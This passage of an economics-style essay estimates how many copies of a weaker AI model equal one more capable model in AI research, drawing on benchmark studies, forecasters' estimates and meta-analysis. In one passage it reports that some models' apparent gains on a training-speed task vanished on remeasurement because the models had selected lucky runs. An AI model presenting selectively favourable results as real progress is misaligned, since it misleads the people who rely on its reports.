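Task difficulty may explain part of the spread. Both sets of results from programming contests favour the more capable model, while the mathematics problems were easy enough for a small model to solve with enough attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical model that extra attempts beat extra training when the task is easy enough and the model that scores the answers is good, and that this advantage shrinks as the task becomes harder. If this carries over to research, γ should be higher for hard research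 problems than for routine ones.

### What a checker contributes

Copies that work alone are useful only if someone can tell which of them succeeded. In the worked example, a randomly picked answer from the weak model has a 5% chance of being right, however many answers the model produces.

An imperfect checker can also make it impossible for the weak model to match the strong one. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and we choose at random among the answers it accepts. The chosen answer is right 51% of the time, and the weak model needs about 15 attempts to match the strong model's 40%, instead of 10. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the chosen answer is right only 34% of the time, and no number of attempts is enough. The weak model can match the strong one only if the checker accepts less than about 8% of wrong answers. If the weak model succeeded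 in only 0.5% of attempts, that limit would fall to about 0.75%. Substituting more copies of a weak model for a stronger one therefore requires a more accurate checker as problems become harder.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer from many attempts at MATH problems. They chose the most common answer, the answer that a scoring model rated highest, or used a combination of the two. When the smaller Llama 3 model went from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share of problems answered correctly by the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

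Automatic tests have faults too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had tests that rejected some correct programs.

Some research results are easy to check. For example, a laboratory can quickly measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to run. But METR (2026) points out that the value of a new pretraining method at the frontier may not be clear until a developer has spent millions of dollars on training. There may be no test for whether a research question is a good one to study.

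Checking also uses compute, which the simple exchange rate leaves out. In METR's experiments on small language models, running experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. If experiments are 80% of the cost, halving the price of inference makes an attempt only 10% cheaper. A stronger model that needs one attempt instead of ten also saves nine sets of experiments. Capability is therefore worth more to a laboratory short of experimental compute than an estimate from contests with free tests would suggest.

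### AI research tasks

Those experiments used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to cut the time needed to train a small language model. METR ran AI agents six times, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. It estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated that the largest budget at which an agent would achieve more than a person was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model.

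GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured the final versions again, because the models had selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. On this task, within METR's budgets, spending more on GPT-5 did not make up for its being less capable than GPT-5.5, although six runs are too few to tell whether more attempts would have succeeded.

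According to METR, if an agent beats a person with $1,000, running it twice won't double the gain, because the first run has already achieved much of what the agent can do. This explanation draws on Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model and is consistent with results from older benchmarks. In RE-Bench (2024), a set of AI research tasks with human scores for comparison, and PaperBench (2025), agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

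Newer models have changed that. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, writes the code. This separates research judgement from coding skill. Each run has up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used in AI research. *TasteVal* plots scores against spending for four of the tasks. On all four, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the best human expert at lower cost, so no crossing point remained within the observed budgets.

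The compute multiplier measures a model's capability. A model that reaches the human experts' score in half the computing time has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. The multiplier measures how capability trades off against experimental compute, but it does not measure how many copies of GPT-4 could do the work of Opus 5.5.

Two further experiments come closer to measuring γ. In one, Jaffe and Sherburn ran several models up to three times on six of the tasks and kept the run with the best validation score. This experiment varies both the model and the number of copies on AI research tasks, so it resembles a small version of the one Trammell proposes. Three copies are far too few to show where the gains from more copies stop, and the copies did not share results with each other, as researchers on a team would.

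The other experiment gave Opus 5.0 more time to think. One version made the model keep working between experiments, which raised its compute multiplier by 38% for 53% more total spending. The model also predicted results more often, set conditions for stopping experiments and searched the literature more widely.

Jaffe and Sherburn don't give an exponent, but we can work out a rough one from these figures. They find that the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since GPT-5.2, so a 38% gain in the multiplier corresponds to about 2.1 points. If 2.1 points are also equivalent to 53% more spending, then exp(2.1 × b) = 1.53 and b is about 0.2, which is within Cunningham and colleagues' range of 0.15 to 0.3. In the common unit, this is a γ of about 1.3 if a tenfold increase in effective training compute adds 15 ECI points, or about 0.8 with the LLaMA slope.

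This estimate is weak. The 95% interval for the 38% gain runs from a loss of 14% to a gain of 118%. At the upper end b is 0.08, and at the lower end extra thinking doesn't help, so no amount of it could replace capability. The spending also includes computing time for experiments and the AI that writes the code, so the model's own inference compute probably rose by more than 53%, which would raise b. The extra compute went to longer thinking rather than more copies, so the exponent for copies could be higher still.

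Capability and inference compute also appear to be complements on these tasks. After 30 hours of computing time, 21% of GPT-5 runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1 runs. If stronger models make better use of a long run, the exchange rate between two models rises with the budget, and a γ measured in short runs will be too low for long projects.

TasteVal also tests what happens without a ready-made checker. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function and the validation data. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Opus 5.0's lead over Opus 4.5 grew from 8-fold to 9.5-fold, so there is little sign that the missing checker hurt the weaker model more. Both models built their own tests in nearly every run. Opus 5.0 often used public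 datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

A model can also avoid some checks by predicting how experiments will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' errors have fallen about halfway from the error of simply repeating the previous score to the lowest error that random variation allows. Better predictions would let a laboratory discard poor ideas from its many copies of a model without testing them.

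Even so, these tasks resemble programming contests more than open-ended research. They set a fixed problem, and in the main experiment they have a fast, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn found no important component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions by the models. The human experts' submissions had none either, so we cannot use TasteVal to estimate how many copies would replace a researcher who has such ideas. None of the studies here measures γ directly on real research.

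Jaffe and Sherburn show how much a direct measurement of b would matter by adding their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model. They treat better choice of experiments as equivalent to about 16% more experimental compute per ECI point. In a fully automated laboratory, progress would then keep accelerating on its own if b exceeded about 0.21. Most of Cunningham and colleagues' range is above that value, but the rough TasteVal estimate of 0.2 is very close to it. If a third of research spending still went to people, only values in the upper half of the range would be high enough, and none would be once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

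## Estimates from forecasters' judgements and research productivity

Another way to estimate γ is to ask how much faster research would go with better researchers. The answers concern real research, which benchmark tasks only imitate, but they rest heavily on judgement. They also describe the pace of progress, so we have to convert them into copies. Suppose tenfold effective training compute makes each copy good enough to multiply the pace by m. The exponent on pace is then log₁₀(m), and we divide it by the percentage rise in pace from 1% more copies. If extra copies never have to wait for experiments, that percentage is λ:

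γ = log₁₀(m) / λ

With m = 4 and λ = 0.5, γ is 0.60/0.5 = 1.20, and it would take 16 times as many copies to match the gain.

### Cheaper copies, faster thinking and better work

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much research labour a laboratory gains from better algorithms when its compute is fixed. He counts labour in units of speed, so doubling it is like having the same staff work twice as fast. His formula has three parts:

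labour gain = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed gain)^0.3 × (gain in work per token)

If tokens cost half as much, the laboratory can run twice as many AI copies. Greenblatt assumes an exponent of 0.7 for parallel work, so this multiplies labour by 1.62 instead of 2. If each copy runs twice as fast at the same cost per token, the same compute supports only half as many copies, and labour is multiplied by 2 × 0.5^0.7, or 1.23. Improvements in the quality of work per token raise labour in full proportion.

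Greenblatt first leaves better work out, to be conservative. He guesses that it is somewhat easier to cut the cost of running a model than to make frontier training more efficient, so an advance that would double training efficiency could instead cut running costs 2.38-fold (2^1.25). A cheaper model is also faster because it has fewer layers for each token to pass through. If its depth and width shrink together, a model with an eighth of the parameters has half the layers, so speed rises with the cube root of the cost reduction. Putting these together,

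2.38^0.7 × (2.38^(1/3))^0.3 = 2.38^0.8 = 2

Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore doubles labour, which means the exponent is 1. Greenblatt calls the exact match a coincidence. He finds values from 0.5 to 2 plausible in place of the 1.25, which would put the final exponent between 0.4 and 1.6. He measures labour in units of speed, so converting to copies requires dividing by 0.7, which gives a central estimate of 1.43 and a range of 0.57 to 2.3.

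This exponent measures how many extra copies, and how much extra speed, a laboratory could get by using an algorithmic advance to improve running efficiency. It differs from γ because it doesn't include any gain in capability. A laboratory would choose capability instead only if it were worth at least as much as the extra copies and speed.

Greenblatt has increased his allowance for better work over time. He first raised the exponent to about 1.1, then to perhaps 1.3 after considering research taste, or how much a researcher learns from each experiment. The best human researchers may have ten times as much research taste as those at the 90th percentile, despite having similar brains and experience, which suggests that AI has a lot of room to improve. He later moved to about 2 because of an argument by Davidson. The two forecasters' estimates are not independent, so their agreement on a figure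 near 2 is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What tenfold effective compute buys

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a fuller breakdown for AI that already matches top human researchers. Greenblatt speculates that tenfold effective compute could simultaneously yield three times as many copies, a 1.25-fold increase in speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. A 20-fold improvement takes someone from the 1,000th best in a profession to the 50th best. To rank an AI that is already better than everyone, he imagines choosing the best person from many Earths.

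Greenblatt prefers to measure quality in standard deviations, with a gain of about 1.2 for each tenfold increase. This measure agrees with rank only in part of the range. A gain of 1.2 standard deviations improves rank roughly 20-fold for someone who starts 1.5 above the median, and about 180-fold for someone who starts 3.5 above. He expects rank to fit better around the level of the best humans and standard deviations to fit better beyond it.

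We still need to know how many copies a standard deviation is worth, which Redwood Research does not estimate. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.7 for parallel work, the gains in copies and speed are together worth 4.1 times as many copies. If a standard deviation is worth three researchers, a figure Davidson has used as an illustration, then 1.2 standard deviations are worth 3.7 copies. All the gains together are then worth about 15 copies, which gives an exponent of 1.2. At ten researchers per standard deviation, the exponent would be 1.8. Both exponents include the gains in copies and speed, so neither is a value of γ for capability alone.

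The evidence for the 1.2 figure comes mostly from tests. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, and Greenblatt estimates that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation in programming contests and a mathematics competition, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Other comparisons give larger gains. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four, or closer to one if it cannot search during play.

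These comparisons show how much better the stronger systems were, but not that a developer could have had the same improvement while also running three times as many copies. The package may therefore count some of the gain twice.

Greenblatt also extrapolates from the time AI takes to pass through the human range. If AI takes two years to go from the level of a laboratory's median employee to that of its best few, a gap of about three standard deviations, then five more years of progress at that rate would add 7.5 standard deviations. His main method, in which he equates five years with a millionfold increase in effective compute, gives 7.2. The agreement is only a weak check, because the two-year figure is an assumption.

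### Davidson's two calculations

Davidson asks how many ordinary researchers would speed up progress as much as one slightly better researcher. He then assumes that the same trade-off holds for each further improvement of that size. Forethought's figure is two doublings of copies for each doubling of effective training compute. This is Davidson's compromise between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments, to which he gives more weight, and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

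He also calculates that, under his median assumptions, a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research go four times as fast if the number of copies stays the same.

For comparison, Davidson did a second calculation from a survey of laboratory researchers for the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. Their answers imply that a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. He combined this ratio with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one, and got only a 2.2-fold increase in pace for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

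His first attempt gave 1.5 because he used a different survey answer, a 2.5-fold gain from replacing a laboratory's actual staff with top researchers. That staff already includes some top researchers. A better AI model replaces every copy of the old one, so comparing two uniform workforces is more appropriate.

The exponents on pace are 0.60 for the fourfold gain and 0.34 for the 2.2-fold gain. What they imply for γ depends on how much extra copies speed up research:

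| Rise in pace from 1% more copies | Where the figure comes from | γ from the fourfold gain | γ from the 2.2-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Forethought's medians, with limited experimental compute | 2.0 | 1.14 |
| 0.4% | Another value that Davidson has suggested | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.5% | Illustration | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.6% | Forethought's λ alone | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.7% | Greenblatt's exponent for parallel work | 0.86 | 0.49 |

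With the illustrative 0.5, the two calculations fall on opposite sides of 1. The same happens for any value between 0.34 and 0.60.

The first row applies to Davidson's model because Forethought multiplies its λ of 0.6 by 0.5 to account for experimental compute. Dividing by 0.6 alone would understate γ by half.

In that row, the fourfold gain gives γ = 2.0, but Davidson put that value into the model, so the row is not further evidence for it. The survey does provide evidence, and its γ of 1.14 is well below his assumption. The first attempt would have given 0.59, meaning that doubling effective compute was worth less than doubling the number of copies, which Davidson thought seemed wrong.

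The survey calculation also depends on Greenblatt's estimate of effective compute. If each tenfold increase in effective compute gives a 2.2-fold gain, a 6.25-fold gain puts about 2.3 tenfold increases between the median researcher and the top. If 1.3 were enough, the survey calculation would match the model's fourfold gain. Greenblatt's estimate also assumes that some of the effective compute goes into extra copies and faster thinking. If all of it went into capability, less would be needed to close the gap between researchers, and the two calculations would be closer.

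### From human researchers to models

These estimates assume that a model that moves up the human range gains the abilities of a person at the higher level. This may not hold, because an AI that matches experts overall can be far better than them at some parts of the job and worse at others, so two models may not differ in the way that two researchers do. An exam score can also rise by a standard deviation without a similar rise in research ability, especially since the standard deviation is calculated from people who take the exam, not from professional researchers.

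Top researchers at a laboratory may also have better projects, more compute and stronger colleagues, and survey respondents may mistakenly credit some of the resulting output to talent. A laboratory full of AI copies, each as good as these researchers, would still have to divide up the same compute.

Estimates based on human researchers could be too high or too low beyond the human range. Redwood Research points out that the best research scientists use experimental compute much better than the median scientist, with no sign of diminishing returns near the top. Returns could still fall sharply just above the human range. Davidson thinks they could instead be larger there, because the first AI to exceed every human might find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone before. He suggests comparing the best researcher with the tenth-best instead of with the median.

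Tadepalli's objection to a constant γ applies here too. In Davidson's illustration, raising researcher quality by one standard deviation has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers, and makes progress 1.5 times as fast. A genius who made progress ten times as fast would then be 5.7 standard deviations above average and equivalent to about 500 average researchers. Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could match such a genius. His model also makes the unrealistic assumption that tripling the workforce always speeds up progress by 50%, and he hopes that the two errors roughly cancel out.

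They would cancel if the model were used only to predict the pace from continued gains in capability, because converting capability into copies and back would then make no difference. But they would not cancel for a laboratory deciding between capability and copies, because the 500 researchers would have to exist and be as useful as the model predicts.

### A return per ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the comparison with human researchers by asking how much research effort rises with each ECI point. Earlier models specified a full equation for combining people, AI and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues think the form of that equation is unclear, because nobody understands the returns to intelligence or the differences between people and AI well enough. To test for acceleration, they need to know only how much a small gain in capability raises research effort, and they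 may be able to measure that without knowing the rest of the equation.

Their threshold of 15% per point comes from recent rates of progress. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year. They estimate from a regression of ECI scores on training compute that tripling efficiency adds about 7.1 points. Laboratories therefore had to triple their research effort each year to keep gaining 7.1 points a year from algorithms. AI could sustain this pace by itself only if each 7.1-point gain tripled research effort, which is about 15% per point in natural logarithms.

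The threshold is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold progress a year for everything that goes into a model. With the rest of their calculation unchanged, that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of the actual return. But it would mean that algorithms alone added 15 ECI points a year, while the ECI rose only about 10 points a year from all causes between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Either progress has since become much faster or the regression overstates how much algorithms add.

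The 9% comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. For the end, they use a survey from the system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point.

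They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. Anthropic has reported that the amount of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

Even if engineers do become four times as productive, research effort would rise by less, because laboratories also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, making it four times as productive raises research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

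An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 9% figure is therefore too uncertain to show which side of the threshold laboratories are on. In a note for METR, two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link in the model is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress.

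### Turning the return into an exponent

A return of 9% per point is not yet an exponent, because it measures the effect on all research effort, including the parts done by people and experiments. To get γ, we need to know how much of research effort comes from AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

return to capability = γ × S_K

where S_K is the share of research spending that goes on inference compute for AI researchers. This holds if laboratories divide their spending to get the most research for their money. Each input's share of spending then equals the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more of it.

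No data on S_K are available. If it is 10%, a 9% return implies a γ of 0.87 per ECI point, or 5.6 when we measure capability by effective training compute. On the effective-compute scale, γ falls to 1.9 if S_K is 30% and to 1.1 if it is 50%. These are net exponents, because the formula counts inference compute instead of copies. The same evidence on productivity is compatible with a very large advantage for capability or almost none, depending on S_K.

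Cunningham and colleagues' range for γ, 0.15 to 0.3 on the ECI, does not help settle this. They take it from Villalobos and Atkinson's work on training and inference compute, so it contains no information about research productivity.

Reported uplift also mixes quality with quantity, because engineers have used AI more as it has improved. A laboratory that switches to a better model and also runs ten times as many agents will see only the combined gain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. Much of the recent change in uplift could therefore have come from quantity.

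The table shows how much this could matter if we take the fourfold uplift at face value and set S_K at 20%. We remove the part of the gain that heavier use would explain, using illustrative increases in use.

| Increase in inference compute for research | Return per ECI point | γ per ECI point | γ on effective training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0.43 | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | 6% | 0.29 | 1.9 |
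| 100-fold | 3% | 0.15 | 0.9 |

If use rose 100-fold, two-thirds of the reported gain came from quantity, and γ falls from 2.8 to 0.9. The calculation is rough, since S_K is unlikely to stay at 20% while use grows so much. It also treats the two causes as separate, although engineers probably run more agents because the agents have become better. A forecaster may therefore want to include the extra use in the return to capability, but it still has to be excluded from γ, which compares better copies with more copies.

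### Varying the model with the number of copies fixed

A controlled trial could separate the two. Cunningham and colleagues' list of missing data includes a randomised trial that measures how much extra capability adds to productivity. METR's 2025 study of open-source developers compared working with AI to working without it, and found that AI slowed them down. To measure the return to capability, researchers would instead have to give every participant AI and vary the model.

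Anthropic has made one comparison of this kind, between Claude's decisions about AI research and those of human researchers, but it covers only a small part of research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. In the game of random draws that Jones used to explain his Hex results, a player needs 1.8 times as many draws as an opponent to win 64% of the time. By that analogy, one Mythos Preview would be worth 1.8 copies of an earlier Claude for a single decision. But nobody has shown that research decisions behave like random draws, and a project involves many decisions that depend on one another.

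A trial that also varied the number of copies would remove the need to guess λ. One group of teams could have 100 agents running a weaker model, a second 100 running a stronger model, and a third 200 running the weaker one. If the second group progressed 30% faster than the first, and the third 15% faster than the first, each copy of the stronger model would be worth about 1.9 doublings of copies, or 3.7 copies of the weaker model. All three groups would need the same experimental compute, and the models would have to differ enough in capability for the trial to detect the effect. Opus 4.8 scores only one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so a trial comparing those two would have to detect an effect of 15% or less.

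Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could get part of this more easily by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The answer for researchers alone would give a direct estimate of the figure we divided by in Davidson's calculations, where changing it from 0.3 to 0.6 halved γ. However, the managers would be judging the value of extra people rather than extra copies.

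## Combining estimates across tasks and model generations

Estimates of the exponent so far range from about 0.5 to 5.6 when capability is measured by effective training compute. Their average would be meaningful only if they all measured the same quantity, but most differ in the task, the models, the tools or the outcome, and usually in several of these.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement between estimates arises only because they use different capability scales or mix net and gross exponents, and we can remove it by converting them. Differences between tasks are harder to remove, because a γ measured on work that is easy to check may not apply to open-ended research.

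Task length matters too, but its effect is hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares three benchmarks of realistic work. In February 2026, the best AI scores were 30% on the benchmark whose tasks take people 2 hours on average, 74% on the one averaging 7 hours, and 4% on the one averaging 29 hours. The 2-hour benchmark gives models no web access and uses an AI to grade answers against a rubric, while the other two allow web access and have experts compare the models' work with a person's. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap in scores comes from task length.

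The spending limit can reverse the ranking of two models. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, tested models on its own accounting benchmark with different spending limits. Most models stopped improving at a limit of about $5, but Claude Fable 5's score rose from about 13% at $1 to 56% at $50, overtaking Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 somewhere between $10 and $50. If Fable 5 is the more capable model on the chosen scale, the estimated net exponent would be negative with a $10 limit and positive with a $50 limit. Giving both models the same limit also doesn't equalise spending, since with the $50 limit Fable 5 used about $32 per run and Muse Spark about $5.

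Studies also measure different outcomes, such as success rates, time saved or the pace of progress. In our worked example of repeated attempts, γ was 1.8 for a laboratory stuck on one problem and 1.3 for a laboratory with many. Averaging these two correct figures would give 1.55, which is wrong for both laboratories.

### Slopes within and across model generations

Differences between model generations can bias an estimate even when the task and the outcome stay the same. Suppose a study tests two older models and two newer ones, with these results in base-10 logarithms:

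| Model | Training compute | Research labour per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Older, small | 1 | 0 |
| Older, large | 2 | 0.6 |
| Newer, small | 2 | 1.1 |
| Newer, large | 3 | 1.7 |

Within each generation, ten times as much training compute adds 0.6 to the base-10 logarithm of the work each copy does, a fourfold increase. A line fitted to all four models has a slope of 0.85, or a sevenfold increase. The newer models have better algorithms, which add 0.5 to the logarithm at the same training compute, but they also have more compute on average, so the slope of the pooled line includes part of the algorithmic gain.

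The slope of 0.6 is the right one for a laboratory that wants to know what it would gain by training the same kind of model with ten times the compute. The relevant slope for forecasting the next generation is 1.1, because average compute rises by 1 and average labour by 1.1 from the older generation to the newer one. This forecast assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving together as they have before. The pooled slope of 0.85 mixes the two slopes and happens to fall halfway between them here. A study that tested a wider range of models within each generation would get a pooled slope closer to 0.6.

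To estimate γ, we want to measure capability on the scale of effective training compute. At a slope of 0.6, the algorithmic gain of 0.5 is equivalent to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 orders of magnitude of compute, so the newer algorithms make training 6.8 times as efficient. If we add 0.83 to the log training compute of the newer models, all four points lie on one line and γ is 0.6. But the points were bound to line up, because we calculated the 6.8 from the same data. Researchers would normally take the efficiency gain from another source. If that gain were only threefold, the pooled slope would be 0.70.

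We met the same problem in converting ECI points to effective training compute.

Comparing only models of the same age doesn't fully separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that laboratories decide how much compute to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are. If they save their largest training runs for their best algorithms, a regression attributes the gains from both to compute. Comparisons within model families that share a training recipe are less prone to this bias, but there are few such families.

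The slope may also change between generations. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. These are trends over time, not returns to compute, but the difference is large enough to make it doubtful that a single slope fits both kinds of model.

### An experiment with 13 models

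Merali (2025) encountered the generation problem in a preregistered experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as correcting a report on investing in Greece or choosing a steel supplier. Merali randomly gave each participant one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and a good grade from an expert doubled the $15 fee.

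Task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress. In a separate regression, ten times as much training compute was associated with about 6% less time. Since training compute grew about sixfold a year, Merali attributes 56% of the annual gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms. The paper's coefficients give 58% and 42%, and its discussion section reports these figures.

Each participant had one chatbot, so the experiment measured how much faster a person works with a better model. These figures don't estimate γ, because the experiment didn't measure how many copies of a weaker model would have given the same help. A 6% time saving for tenfold compute is an exponent of 0.03 on human speed, so pooling it with an exponent of 1.2 from board games would make no sense.

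The split between compute and algorithms is also doubtful. A commenter on *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali's online summary, objected that it exaggerates the role of compute, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. This is the pooled-slope problem again. Randomly assigning models to people made Merali's comparison of the 13 models fair, but it didn't remove this problem, because developers had already chosen each model's compute. A single regression with both compute and release date could in principle separate the two, but Merali gets the split by subtracting the result of one regression from that of another.

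The regression on compute includes only participants with AI, but the one on release date also includes those without it and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Even if all 13 models saved the same amount of time, the release-date line would slope downwards, because everyone without AI is at its left-hand end. The part that Merali attributes to algorithms may therefore include some of the benefit of having any AI at all.

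The compute slope is too imprecise to support the split in any case. Its 95% interval runs from 16% less time per tenfold increase in compute to 6% more. Even if we take the annual gain of 8% as exact, compute could account for none of it or for more than all of it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression treats 316 completed tasks as independent even though they involve at most 13 different amounts of training compute.

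Preregistration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. The paper cites a 2024 registration for an earlier experiment with translators. Merali's May 2025 registration matches the paper's experiment much better, and its main analysis is the effect of training compute. That effect is not statistically significant, but the effect of release date is. Merali had also planned to recruit 250 professionals from five professions, including software engineers, and to test 16 models.

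#### Differences between tasks and outcomes

Merali calls a task agentic if it requires several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to AI raised participants' total earnings by $0.34 a minute on agentic tasks and by $1.58 a minute on the others. Task time also fell less per year on agentic tasks, by 4.8% compared with 10.7%, but this difference is much less certain. When Merali adjusts for participants' backgrounds, abilities and experience with AI, both annual falls are about 10%. Participants used a text chatbot with little access to tools, so we can't apply either result to the coding agents that laboratories now use.

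Merali (2024), an earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports that a tenfold increase in compute made translators 12.3% faster. This is about twice the later experiment's figure but well within its interval, so translation may not benefit more from better models than the later experiment's tasks do. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, which is a reason for caution in applying either experiment to AI researchers.

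The choice of outcome can change a result more than the choice of task. Among submissions good enough to earn the basic fee, average time was 6% lower with AI, but average earnings per minute, excluding bonuses, were 50% higher. (The published figure, adjusted for profession and task, is 81%.) Because the basic fee was fixed, the 6% and the 50% come from the same completion times. They differ because a few people who finish very quickly raise average earnings per minute a lot but lower average time only a little.

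Whether model capability appears to affect quality depends on which outcome is measured. Merali also had experts grade answers that the models produced alone on the non-agentic tasks. These grades rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in training compute. Answers from people working with the models scored around 4.3, whichever model they used. People improved the answers of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse.

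One reader of the online summary thought the flat line for people with AI did not fit the points in the chart, and estimated a slope of 0.3 by eye instead of the reported −0.03. Merali replied that the regression weights the points differently because each is an average over a different number of participants, and that it also adjusts for some models having been used on harder tasks. This explains why the line looks wrong, but it doesn't show that quality is flat. Another reader noted that the result seems to depend on two outlying models. The 95% interval on the slope runs from −0.33 to 0.27, so the quality of assisted work could still be rising about half as fast as that of the models' own answers.

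When AI does AI research, the models' own answers are the more relevant outcome, because the result doesn't depend on a user. To estimate γ from those answers, we would also need to know how many answers from a weaker model are worth one higher-graded answer.

### Pooling estimates that really differ

If several estimates are on the same scale and measure the same outcome on different tasks, we can combine them with a random-effects model, which doesn't assume that γ is the same for every task. *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) describes a model in which the true values for the different studies follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Here μ is the average exponent across tasks, and τ measures how much the true exponent varies from task to task. If τ is zero, the estimates differ only because of measurement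 error.

Each estimate gets a weight of

1/(s² + τ²)

where s is its standard error. When τ is zero, precise studies dominate the average. When τ is large, the weights become more equal, because even a perfect measurement on one task gives limited information about the others.

These three exponents are invented for illustration:

| Task | γ | Standard error | Weight if τ = 0 | Weight if τ = 0.48 |
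|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.7 | 0.1 | 76% | 40% |
| Programming contests | 1.2 | 0.2 | 19% | 35% |
| Open-ended research | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5% | 25% |

With τ = 0, the average is 0.86, close to the result for mathematics. But the estimates are much further apart than their standard errors can explain. The commonly used DerSimonian–Laird method calculates τ from this excess spread and gives 0.48. The average is then 1.20, with a standard error of 0.31 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.81.

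That interval is for the average over all tasks of this kind. A laboratory usually wants the exponent for one new task, which may be above or below the average. The prediction interval covers this value, and to calculate it we add the two sources of uncertainty:

1.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.48² + 0.31²)

This gives a range from 0.08 to 2.3, nearly twice as wide as the confidence interval. More studies would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce the differences between tasks. With a hundred studies like these, we would know the average to within about 0.1, but the exponent for a new task could still be 0.95 above or below it. *pimeta* (2021), which describes software for these calculations, notes that experts recommend reporting both intervals.

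Even the range from 0.08 to 2.3 is too narrow, because three studies are far too few to estimate τ. With three studies, the usual small-sample correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 12.7, and the resulting interval, from −6 to 8.5, is too wide to be useful. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) found in simulations that such intervals can be much too narrow even with this correction, and suggests that they are valid only with 25 or more studies. The calculation also assumes that the true exponents are normally distributed, which may be false. Fewer than 25 independent estimates of γ exist, and no combination of them can give a reliable prediction interval for AI research.

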